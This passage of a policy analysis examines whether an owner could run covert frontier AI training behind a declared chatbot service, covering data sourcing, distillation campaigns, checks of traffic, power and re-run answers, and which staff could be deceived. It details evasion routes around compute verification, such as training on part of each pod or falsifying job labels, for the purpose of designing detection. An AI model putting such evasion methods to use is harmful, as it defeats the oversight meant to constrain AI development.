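Secretly mining cryptocurrency takes almost no data, but a language model learns from trillions of words that somebody has to gather. The sixth premise of the argument that a cover story can succeed is that this data reaches the cluster without raising questions. Many people would expect that premise to fail, because the best-known AI companies collect data conspicuously, by crawling the web, buying publishers' archives and hiring contractors to write and grade answers.

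A covert project might not need to do all of that, and each kind of data work exposes it to different people. When it downloads text and media, website operators can see the visits. The owner can clean and store the material entirely on its own machines. Buying human work, such as labels, expert answers or training environments (practice tasks for reinforcement learning), involves people outside the project. Copying another model's outputs leaves a record with the company that runs that model.

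### The size of a training corpus

The 15 trillion tokens behind the larger Swiss model, which *Apertus* (2025) documents, make a convenient example. Two bytes are enough to number every token in a vocabulary of up to 65,536:

15 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 30 terabytes

In practice a corpus takes up somewhat more space. *FineWeb*, a public Hugging Face dataset with the same number of tokens, takes up 44 terabytes on disk, according to its page. Some recent models also have vocabularies too large to store each token in two bytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a copy at four bytes per token would need about 130 terabytes.

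Any large data center could store the 30-terabyte corpus without buying equipment. One checkpoint of the 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculations takes about 8 terabytes, so the corpus is smaller than four checkpoints. Storing it would cost $1,350 at the price of $90 per 2-terabyte drive that Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations. A 10-gigabit line would deliver the corpus in under seven hours.

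The run would also read its data slowly. Over 150 days:

30 terabytes ÷ 12,960,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 megabytes per second

Two 72-GPU racks serving text at full speed would send and receive more data than that, and the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators is equivalent to nearly 1,400 such racks. An engineer watching the cluster's external connection would have no reason to notice the transfer.

Video takes far more space than text. At 5 megabits a second, an assumed but ordinary streaming rate, an hour of high-definition video takes up 2.25 gigabytes. A million hours would fill 2.25 petabytes, 75 times as much as the text. A hundred million hours would fill 225 petabytes and take almost six years to download over a 10-gigabit line, so the project would need much faster lines and a storage system that somebody has to order, install and pay for.

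Training does not need the original image and audio files, because a tokenizer first converts them into tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Swiss team continued training its models on a mixture of text, images and audio, using about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. At four bytes each, 4 trillion tokens take up 16 terabytes. The media files are therefore conspicuous mainly where somebody downloads and converts them, and a verifier who inspects only the training cluster might never see them.

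Training data takes up little physical space and also has ordinary uses. Baker and colleagues rate it as only "somewhat" specialized to large-scale AI, since smaller projects use similar text collections and records of human feedback.

### What public collections make unnecessary

A project that trains on text may not have to collect any. Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots, has been running since 2007 and holds petabytes of data. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 of its snapshots into the FineWeb dataset. They extracted the text from the web pages and removed adult sites, non-English text and obvious junk, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates within each snapshot cut this to 20 trillion, and further filters cut it to 15 trillion.

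The paper's eight authors published both the dataset and the software that produced it. To choose their filters, they trained more than 70 small models on different versions of the data, using an estimated 80,000 H100-hours. The example cluster could do that much computing in less than an hour. Anyone who downloads the finished dataset can skip the crawling and most of the cleaning, and does not need staff for that work.

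Other groups have built datasets from the same archive. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, including 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens that a model generated from the original text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that FineWeb has grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens. Its researchers processed one Common Crawl snapshot with the FineWeb software and obtained about 200 billion tokens.

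Would this be enough for a frontier run? Penedo and colleagues say FineWeb is large enough for a model with more than 500 billion parameters under the Chinchilla rule, a rule of thumb for how much data suits a model of a given size. By the formula of six times parameters times tokens, that model would take:

6 × 500 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4.5e25 FLOP

The example cluster could do ten times as much computation in 150 days. Under the same rule, the ideal amount of data grows with the square root of the compute, which comes to about 47 trillion tokens for the full run. The project could go through today's FineWeb two and a half times, which is within the usual range of one to a few passes. It could also add text in other languages or computer code, without needing a crawler for any of this.

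There may be enough public text to train a large model, but its quality may be too low. *Motif 3* (2026), a report by Motif Technologies, describes a 314-billion-parameter model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of them from Nvidia's Nemotron collections. The company says the model competes with leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But only 13.2 billion parameters are active for each token, so pretraining took about 1e24 FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Motif's result shows that public data can support a capable model, but it doesn't settle whether a project could match the best companies without the private data they collect and buy.

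### Crawlers, licenses and paid work

An owner who wants fresher or rarer text has to crawl the web for it. Penedo and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and that crawling at scale takes significant resources and expertise. If an average page yields 1,000 tokens, a crawler would have to download about 1,900 pages every second to collect 15 trillion tokens, or 15 billion pages, in 90 days. The real number would be at least twice as high, because much of what a crawler downloads fails the filters.

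A website can see the network address of each crawler that visits it, and most large crawlers also give their names. Website operators notice when a crawler slows their servers or ignores their rules, and they have publicly identified and blocked AI companies' crawlers. Those companies train models openly, so these cases are weak evidence of how quickly operators would trace a crawler whose owner wanted to stay unknown. Identifying the owner also does not show how they will use the text, since search engines have to crawl the web too.

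A license gives the project text that nobody can crawl, such as a publisher's archive, but it involves a seller who keeps a copy of the contract. Publishers have announced some of their deals with AI companies. A covert buyer could ask for confidentiality, as ordinary buyers do, but the seller would still know who paid and what rights the buyer wanted. It would be odd for a weather center to buy the right to train a language model.

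Human work involves many more people. A project that wanted 100,000 expert answers, each taking an hour, would need 250 contractors working 20 hours a week for 20 weeks. Contractors who label data have spoken to journalists about their work, sometimes naming the AI company behind it. But they usually work through an intermediary and see only their own tasks. A chemist who writes answers for the project learns that somebody is improving an AI system, without learning whether it is a small permitted model or a forbidden one. If the project has declared its cluster to be an inference service, it could explain her work as testing.

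That explanation becomes less convincing as the work gets more specialized. Testing a finished model requires a limited set of questions, but reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new tasks with automatic scoring. A programmer who has built hundreds of these tasks for a service that supposedly never changes its model might ask what they are for. Some projects need less outside help because their own models produce much of the material. Motif's engineers used an early version of their model to find its weaknesses, then generated more training examples to address them.

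### Drives carried to Malaysia

Engineers have also carried data across a border in suitcases. In *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, Huang and Lin (2025) of the Wall Street Journal report that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives. The drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, an AI developer that the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data, trained a model and flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

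Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes, which assumes that each of the 60 drives held 80 terabytes. The Journal's wording better fits a total of 80 terabytes, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive. Either amount would have traveled in the same four suitcases.

The company flew the data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. That implies a connection of roughly 100 megabits a second, which would take 74 days to transfer 80 terabytes. A 10-gigabit line would take 18 hours. A frontier cluster with ordinary commercial connections would not need couriers, so a verifier should not expect to find any.

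Huang and Lin learned the details of the operation from people involved in it and from a corporate registry document. As far as the article shows, customs did not expose the operation. The document existed because the company had tried to attract less scrutiny. It had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but when Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who used their chips, the data center asked it to work through a Malaysian company instead, and the new company had to register.

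The preparation also involved more people than the flight did. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks improving the datasets and adjusting the training program, because they would have little chance to make major changes afterward. If each server held the usual eight chips, the operation used about 2,400 chips, close to the 2% of the example cluster that compute accounting could easily miss.

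The case is an imperfect match for covert training because the company may have broken no law. According to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether anyone had breached its rules. The ministry said that Malaysian law does not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to moving Nvidia chips to China. Authorities in both countries focused on the chips, and nobody in either article proposed controlling the data.

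### Copying another model's answers

A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude models in violation of Anthropic's terms of service. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

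| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What pointed to the company, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic and shared payment methods; data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Data attached to the requests and traces of its infrastructure; the timing fitted its public product plans |

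Anthropic also compared network addresses, and other companies that had seen the same behavior on their platforms confirmed some of its findings. The traffic stood out because tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

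The copied material was small. If an average exchange came to 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would make 32 billion tokens, or 64 gigabytes at two bytes per token, which would fit on a laptop. An inspector at the training cluster would have little chance of noticing it, and only the company that sold the answers could have seen the copying.

These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. It published its conclusions without the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check them. It also can't know how many campaigns it missed. Some of the accounts belonged to services that resell access to many customers. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed copying requests with unrelated ones.

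Even a correct accusation of distillation identifies who is copying but not where the training happens or how large it is, since distillation is often used to make small models. It would still give a verifier a strong lead. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and an agreement could add the verifier to that list. But an owner with its own capable model can generate similar data inside the cluster, where no outside company keeps a record.

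### What a declared business would explain

The table compares these activities by who could notice them and which declared purposes would explain them. The last column is a judgment of how much a verifier would learn from each activity.

| Activity | Who could notice | Businesses that explain it | Value as evidence of covert training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading public text collections | Hardly anyone outside | AI research, search | Low |
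| Crawling billions of web pages | Website operators | Search; a chatbot that looks things up, in part | Low to moderate, since it shows collection only |
| Storing the finished corpus | Storage staff, inspectors | AI research, search | Low at a research company, high in a cluster declared as inference only |
| Collecting raw video in petabytes | Storage and network staff, website operators | A video service | Moderate |
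| Buying labels, expert answers and training environments | Contractors and their agencies | Permitted fine-tuning, testing an existing model | Moderate, rising with the number and difficulty of the tasks |
| Copying a rival's outputs by the million | The rival | Almost none, since a comparison of products needs far fewer | High as a lead to the company |

Search is the most useful cover for collecting data, but it covers less of the cleaning. A search company also removes duplicates and junk, but it would judge its cleaned data by how well people find what they look for. Penedo and colleagues judged their dataset by training models on it. An inspector could ask the data team how it chose between filters, and a search company should have an answer that doesn't involve training language models.

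Stored training data is most revealing in a cluster whose owner declares only inference. A chatbot service has to store its models, software and users' conversations. If it also stores trillions of tokens of cleaned web text in the format that training software reads, the owner has to explain why. Encryption could hide the contents and leave only some tens of terabytes of unexplained data, an amount too ordinary to prove anything. The corpus would probably still be on the disks during an inspection, because developers keep training data to debug a run or reuse it.

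Where an agreement permits some training, the verifier can ask for the data. Scher suggests that owners log it so that inspectors can check it for forbidden improvements, though he warns that these could be difficult to detect. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed methods for verifying that a model learned from particular data, but Scher thinks the methods need more research before anyone can use them. Such methods could check the data declared for a small permitted run, but the owner of a covert run would not declare any data to check.

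### Which data staff would learn the truth

Most people who handle the data could do their jobs without learning what it is for. Engineers who run a crawler know that they are collecting text, technicians who install disks know only how many there are, and contractors see only their own tasks.

The people who prepare the final corpus are much harder to deceive. They choose how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose a model should read, and they convert the text with that model's tokenizer. They could believe that the model is a small one until they learn how many tokens it will consume. At 47 trillion tokens, any model that uses more than about 35 billion parameters for each token will exceed the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP:

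6 × 35 billion × 47 trillion ≈ 1e25 FLOP

An engineer who keeps the run supplied with data can do this calculation without seeing the chips or the program. The owner could give her a false total, but she would see the run need more data than that.

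## Checking a claimed inference service against its user traffic

A verifier can estimate the size of a claimed inference service from the tokens it generates, much as an engineer who supplies data to a training run can estimate the run's size from the tokens it processes. The argument that a cover story could succeed depends on the service having believable users, and keeping 100,000 accelerators busy would take a very large number of them.

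### From chips to users

In an honest service, two calculations should give about the same total:

tokens delivered = chips in service × tokens per chip per second × seconds

tokens delivered = users × tokens per user

Income and network traffic should also be consistent with that total, so an owner who invents one of these numbers has to make the others fit.

The best public figures come from DeepSeek, which disclosed one day's statistics for its V3 and R1 models at the end of February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. The service ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the same totals for the day, 608 billion tokens of input and 168 billion of output. The rate per chip follows:

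226.75 servers × 8 GPUs = 1,814 GPUs

168 billion tokens ÷ 1,814 GPUs ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1,072 output tokens per second per GPU

At the same rate, the example cluster would write:

100,000 GPUs × 1,072 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 9.3 trillion tokens a day

That is 55 times the output of DeepSeek's service on that day. If each user received 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words, the cluster would need about 930 million users a day. At 2,000 tokens each, it would need 4.6 billion, more than half the world's population. A real service could need fewer users, because reasoning models such as R1 write long chains of thought before they answer and programs can request far more text than anyone reads. Even so, the owner would have to run one of the most heavily used services in the world.

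DeepSeek compiled these statistics itself, but tests on similar chips give rates within a factor of three. In 2025 NVIDIA reported 556 tokens per second for each H200 running R1 when requests arrived one by one, and 1,253 when the chips could process them in bulk. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an attempt to match DeepSeek's system on 96 H100s that reached 22,300 output tokens per second per server, or about 2,800 per GPU. The test used uniform requests, so a working service would normally achieve less.

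### Why the rate per chip is hard to pin down

Newer chips generate tokens much faster. In July 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company, measured 6,496 output tokens per second per GPU for R1 on a rack of Nvidia Blackwell chips. In April, Nvidia had reported 8,064 for the GB300, an improved version of Blackwell, on MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark. Either type of GPU has roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the example cluster would need about 40,000 of them.

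| Chips and test | Output tokens per second per chip | Chips in the cluster | Tokens per day | Daily users at 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, requests one by one (2025) | 556 | 100,000 | 4.8 trillion | 480 million |
| H800, DeepSeek's real service (2025) | 1,072 | 100,000 | 9.3 trillion | 930 million |
| H100, test on 96 GPUs (2025) | about 2,800 | 100,000 | 24 trillion | 2.4 billion |
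| Blackwell rack (July 2026) | 6,496 | 40,000 | 22 trillion | 2.2 billion |
| GB300 (April 2026) | 8,064 | 40,000 | 28 trillion | 2.8 billion |

The rows differ by a factor of six although the computing power and the model are the same. Software explains some of this. The GB300 reached only 2,907 tokens per second on the same test six months earlier, so better software alone made it 2.77 times as fast. Suppose a verifier still expected the older rate and the owner had installed the newer software:

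2,907 ÷ 8,064 ≈ 36%

The owner could deliver every expected token with 36% of the chips and use the other 64% for about 2.9e26 FLOP of training in 150 days. A verifier would therefore have to update its expected rate often. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software raised performance by up to another 1.6 times in the round published in September 2026, and that the new Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack. Rates for newly released models change even faster. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement within 26 days of the model's release.

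The choice of model affects output more than the choice of software does. In the same MLPerf round, a GB300 running Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters produced 259 tokens per second, about a thirtieth of its rate with R1. R1 has more parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and does much less arithmetic for each token. An owner who served the Llama model on the example cluster would deliver only 0.9 trillion tokens a day and would have an honest explanation for the low output.

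A service that answers quickly produces fewer tokens per chip, because each chip handles fewer requests at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measured 1,388 tokens per second per GPU when each user received 30 tokens per second, but only 249 when each received 100. These figures count input as well as output, so they are not comparable with those in the table. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes another configuration, in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the rate per GPU from about 5,900 to 200. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, which helps explain why its chips produced so much.

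A verifier can settle most of this by asking which model, chips and software the owner uses, then running the same combination on a few chips of its own. It can check the speed each user receives by buying a subscription and timing the answers. Slow answers would contradict an owner's claim that it needs so many chips to provide a fast service.

Input token counts can also overstate how much computing a service does. When many requests begin with the same text, a service can store the intermediate results and reuse them, as DeepSeek did for 56% of its input. The saving is much larger for AI agents, which reread a long history of their work at every step. In the agent sessions that SemiAnalysis collected, half of the requests had more than 140,000 input tokens, and a perfect cache could have supplied 99.2% of the input of a typical request. An owner could therefore truthfully report a huge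 number of tokens that took little computing, so the verifier needs separate totals for output, new input and reused input.

### Income and network traffic

DeepSeek's income shows that revenue can be a poor guide to how many tokens a service handles. Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site, reports that DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 from the day's tokens if it had charged its R1 price for all of them, while renting the GPUs at $2 an hour each would have cost $87,072. Its actual income was much lower because its website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1 and prices fell at night. Scaled up to the example cluster, the theoretical income would be about $31 million a day and the rental cost $4.8 million.

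An honest service could earn anywhere from almost nothing to billions of dollars in 150 days. If it earns little, somebody still has to pay the $720 million that the chips would cost to rent, and a verifier can ask why. Invoices are more useful for checking companies that buy access for their own programs, since an auditor can identify and contact each one.

Network traffic shows even less. At two bytes per token, the cluster's output and a proportionate amount of input would come to:

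(9.3 trillion + 33.5 trillion) × 2 bytes ≈ 86 terabytes a day

86 terabytes ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1 gigabyte per second, or 8 gigabits per second

A single 10-gigabit line could carry this much text. Real traffic is heavier because servers wrap small pieces of text in addresses and formatting, but even a hundredfold increase would use less than 3% of the external network capacity of one 72-GPU rack. Encryption hides the contents, so an observer could not tell whether a steady 8 gigabits a second was user text, backups or video. Traffic volume is therefore more useful for refuting a claim than for confirming it. If the owner says the service produced 9 trillion tokens yesterday and the building's lines carried a tenth of the necessary data, either the owner is wrong or the text never left the building.

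### Honest reasons for missing traffic

Demand for a chatbot varies with the time of day, and an owner has to buy enough chips for the busiest hour. DeepSeek used 278 servers at its peak, and on average 18% of that number were not serving users. When demand fell at night, it moved servers to research and training, which is sensible for a company not restricted by an agreement. In the example cluster, training on the same 18% share for 150 days would provide about 8.3e25 FLOP, four times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

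DeepSeek's figures cover one company on one day, and many services would have more unused capacity than that. A new service may have bought chips for customers it doesn't have yet, and another may keep spare chips in case a data center fails.

Some owners fill quiet hours with batch work, such as summarizing a customer's document archive overnight. This work produces tokens without live users, so a verifier who counted only chatbot users would miss it. An owner can still document it with customer records, bills and finished files.

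Internal use is the hardest explanation to test. A company can have its own AI agents write code, check documents or run experiments around the clock. Because the requests come from its own machines, there are no subscribers, no income and little traffic outside the building. An honest company could show what the agents produced and introduce the employees who assigned the tasks. But reinforcement learning also consists mostly of inference without outside users, so an owner who trained a model this way could accurately describe most of the work as "our own agents solving problems."

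The verifier then has to find out how the answers were used. Answers that an agent writes for an engineer end up in a program or a report, while in reinforcement learning the owner scores the answers and uses the scores to update the model. If the model's parameters keep changing from one day's answers to the next, the owner is training it, regardless of who reads the answers. An agreement could also require approval for models that companies use only internally, so that the owner couldn't switch to a newly trained model without declaring it.

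### Traffic and power together

An honest service can have low traffic because it is unpopular, or high power use because it is popular, so either sign alone is weak evidence of covert training. Low traffic combined with high power use is harder to explain, because a chip without requests should draw much less power.

The earlier power model, with 250 watts of constant draw per accelerator and up to 850 more for work, gives an idea of the size of the gap. If the example cluster's 100 MW divides the same way, 23 MW is constant and 77 MW depends on work. At 30% of full traffic, the cluster should draw about:

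23 MW + 0.3 × 77 MW ≈ 46 MW

If the meter reads 95 MW, about 49 MW needs another explanation. This estimate assumes that power rises in a straight line with traffic, which is a simplification. A service that spreads few requests over many chips uses more energy per token, and one that sells very fast answers does this deliberately. The verifier would therefore have to measure the declared service's power draw at several levels of traffic.

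| | Low traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Low power** | Consistent with idle chips, and rules out most large training runs | Too many tokens for the energy used, so the owner may have exaggerated them or served them elsewhere |
| **High power** | Contradicts the claim unless the owner can show batch work, internal use or very fast answers | Consistent with a busy service, though the answers still need checking |

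Low traffic and high power use together are stronger evidence of covert training than the two signs considered separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of honest services and 60% of covert training clusters have low traffic, and that 50% of honest services and 95% of covert clusters have high power use. Low traffic then multiplies the odds of covert training by 3, and high power use multiplies them by 1.9. If the two signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 6. But in honest services, power use follows traffic, so perhaps only 2% show both signs, compared with 55% of covert clusters. Seeing both signs then multiplies the odds by about 27. A verifier who initially put the probability of covert training at 2% would raise it to about 36%, compared with 10% if it had treated the signs as independent.

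Comparing traffic and power hour by hour makes the check more precise. If requests halve at three in the morning, power should fall too, unless batch work fills the gap. If power stays flat all night at a service with no batch customers, the inspector has a specific discrepancy to raise with the owner.

### Re-running a sample of answers

An owner could respond by using programs that pose as users and send millions of questions. If the cluster answers them all, the token count and the power use will agree, but the chips can't train a model while they are answering. To free them for training, the owner has to claim tokens that the chips never produced, or run a small model and claim that the output came from a large one. A verifier can detect both by sampling claimed answers at random, running the declared model on the same questions and comparing the results.

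The sample can be small. If 1% of the answers were false, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss them is:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

At 0.1%, it would take 3,000 checks to reach the same 5%. Neither number depends on how many answers the service gives. Checking 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each means regenerating 1.5 million tokens, which would take one GPU about 23 minutes at DeepSeek's average rate. The actual GPU time would be higher because the verifier's machine has to hold the whole model and would run it inefficiently, but it would still be tiny for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

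The owner could still choose which answers to show, so the verifier needs a record that the owner can't change afterward. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to get one without letting either government see the other's secrets. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and describes the paper as a working draft meant to attract criticism. The system would work as follows:

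1. Engineers divide the cluster into pods of a few hundred accelerators, and each pod can communicate with the outside only through monitored links.
2. Devices called network taps copy everything that passes through these links and send the verifier only hashes of the data. The owner calculates the same hashes to make sure that the taps send nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the original data and a list of what it says each stretch of traffic was.
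4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching data, and whatever else is necessary to repeat the computation, into a sealed room inside the data center.
5. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, re-run the model and compare the answers. The room releases a result only if the computers agree.

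The chip that repeats the computation never receives the owner's claimed answer, so tampering with that chip wouldn't help the owner fake a match. If the owner can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. A wrong answer leads to an investigation, because a technical fault could have caused it.

The taps would also make it hard to remove a trained model from a pod. A pod of 288 GPUs writing at DeepSeek's rate sends out about 53 gigabytes of text a day. At that rate, sending out a model with 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take nearly 13 days, and random checks would soon find a part of the model that no question could have produced.

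Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the share of a cluster used for training, would be enough to stop covert development. Repeating individual computations provides much more information than these totals. Cankaya argues that a violator has to escape every check to stay hidden, because the verifier needs to catch only one false answer.

### What exists and what could go wrong

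Nobody has built the whole system, though some parts exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, and the exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record its traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version that is harder to reprogram, which nobody has made. The proposed arrangement of taps that check one another still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it.

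The taps suit inference best. To monitor training, the verifier would have to enclose the whole cluster or find a way to tap the fast network between servers. Even for inference, Cankaya is unsure how much of the outgoing traffic an owner could explain, since the same links also carry remote logins, file transfers and server management traffic.

Privacy is another obstacle. The owner would have to keep users' conversations, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the verifier might ask for them. At two bytes per token, 150 days of the example cluster's traffic comes to about 13 petabytes, and the disks would cost well under a million dollars. Explaining to users why a company that promised to delete their conversations had kept them would be a bigger problem than paying for the disks. The verifier's computers would also handle the model and its users' questions. Cankaya warns that leaking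 even a few bits from the sealed room could matter, and that a dishonest computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Repeating a computation can give a different answer even when nobody cheats. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if calculated from left to right and 1 if the subtraction is done first. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is processing, and the small difference that results can occasionally change a token, after which the two answers diverge.

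If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, about 5% of 500-token answers would differ, and 3,000 checks would raise some 146 false alarms. The verifier could avoid most of them by checking each token separately, starting from the owner's recorded text up to that point. It would find about 150 isolated mismatches among 1.5 million tokens, whereas an invented answer would be wrong almost throughout. Cankaya also cites Verde, a system that produces identical results on several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers. Owners might resist using 32-bit numbers because services usually use shorter ones for speed.

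Some unexplained mismatches would remain, and an owner could blame malfunctions for real violations. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against treating every mismatch as a violation. He suggests that the two sides test the system together to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and that they agree in advance on how to investigate.

Re-running a question can't show that it came from a real user. If the owner's own programs send the questions, the answers will pass every check, but the verifier won't know what they are for. A verifier could ask to contact a random sample of the accounts, as with a commercial cloud's customers, although a free service may have only its users' email addresses.

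The hardest case is a real service that uses only part of the cluster. If 22,000 of the 100,000 chips train a model while the rest answer real questions, checks of the users and sampled answers would find nothing wrong. Total output would be 22% below capacity, which is well within the uncertainty about the rate per chip. Comparing traffic with power for the whole building might not reveal the training, but comparing them for each pod would. With 300 chips per pod, about 73 of the 333 pods would draw full power and deliver almost no text.

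An owner could try to avoid this by training on a fifth of the chips in every pod, but the monitored links between pods would be too narrow for ordinary training. Every pod would also deliver 22% less text than expected from its power use. To detect that shortfall, the verifier would need to know the expected rate to within about 20%. Published benchmarks of the rate differ sixfold, and it is still unknown how closely a verifier could estimate it by testing the owner's own model, chips and software.

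## Which staff can be deceived and which cannot

If power readings and user traffic leave it unclear whether an inference service is genuine, the verifier can question its staff. The last premise of the argument that a cover story can succeed is that only a few staff know the truth and none of them talks. How small this group can be depends on what each job reveals to the person doing it.

Baker and colleagues list who would know about each type of violation. Their list has fewer roles for undeclared use of a known cluster than for a hidden cluster, since nobody is hiding the building. For undeclared use, it includes researchers, officials, the staff who manage the cluster, "spoofers" (the engineers who defeat the verifier's devices), and people who work on a permitted project that the owner has altered to hide the forbidden one.

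An engineer who manages the switches has information about a training run even if she doesn't realize the run is happening.

### What each role sees

The table covers the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators, whose owner says it serves a chatbot while most of the chips are training a model. "For a time" means the person can believe the story until they look closely or compare what they know with a colleague. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tested how long such staff would stay deceived.

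| Role | What the person sees | Does a chatbot service account for it? | What would expose the story | Can the owner deceive them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | Halls, power lines, cooling plant | Yes | Almost nothing, since a real inference site looks the same | Throughout |
| Cooling technicians | Heat, pumps, alarms | Mostly | Knowing that a chatbot's heat output usually falls at night | Throughout |
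| Electrical engineers | Power draw from second to second | No, if it has a steady rhythm | Knowing how synchronized training draws power | For a time |
| Guards | Who comes and goes | Yes | Recognizing visitors from an AI laboratory | Throughout |
| Procurement staff | Orders for chips, switches and disks | Mostly | Knowing what inference clusters normally buy | Throughout |
| Finance staff | Income, invoices, payroll | Partly | Learning how many chips earn that income | For a time |
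| The chatbot's own engineers and support staff | Users, requests, complaints | Only a small cluster | Learning how many chips the service is supposed to need | For a time |
| Network engineers | Traffic between racks | No | Experience with either training or inference | For a time |
| Storage engineers | Enormous files, saved at regular intervals | No | Recognizing checkpoints | For a time |
| Cluster administrators | Jobs and accounts, and often programs and files | Only the labels do | Opening a program | For a time |
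| Vendor field engineers | Broken parts, error logs, how urgent repairs are | Partly | Comparing the site with other customers' clusters | For a time |
| Data contractors | Their own tasks | Yes, as testing | Almost nothing | Throughout |
| Engineers who prepare the training corpus | Its contents and size | No, but a small permitted model might | Calculating the training compute | For a time |
| Researchers on small experiments | Their own results | No, but permitted research might | Seeing their methods in a much larger run | For a time |
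| Training engineers and lead researchers | The run itself | No | Doing their job | No |
| Site managers | Reports from every department | Mostly | Reading the reports side by side | For a time |
| Project managers and officials who order the run | Its goal, budget and deadline | No | Doing their job | No |
| Officials who sign the declaration | Paperwork | Yes | Visiting the site with an expert | Throughout |
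| People who falsify records | The true entry and the false one | No | Doing their job | No |

### People who have to know

A training engineer watches the model's error fall from hour to hour, so she would realize on her first day that the cluster was not just running a chatbot. The owner could instead tell her, falsely, that the verifier has approved the training run in confidence. This would sound routine, because four of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require an authority's approval before training. She would then know that the cluster is training a model, but not that the training breaks the agreement.

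The owner would gain her cooperation, but she would have no reason to lie to an inspector who asked about her work. She could also discover the violation by checking the owner's declaration and finding her run missing. So the owner would have to keep her away from the verifier until the training ended.

People who falsify records know that an entry is false, though they may not know what it hides. If a manager tells an administrator to label a job as something else "for security reasons," the administrator might assume that the job is classified but legal. Someone who copies the administrator's false figures into a report doesn't know they are false. The administrator is therefore a potential witness to a false declaration, while the person who copies the figures can at most say where they came from.

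Defeating the verifier's devices takes rarer skills. Baker and colleagues expect that an owner would need hardware security researchers to tamper with hardware. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and another said Europe has at least 200 serious ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report a violation. This check would miss specialists whom a state had trained in secret.

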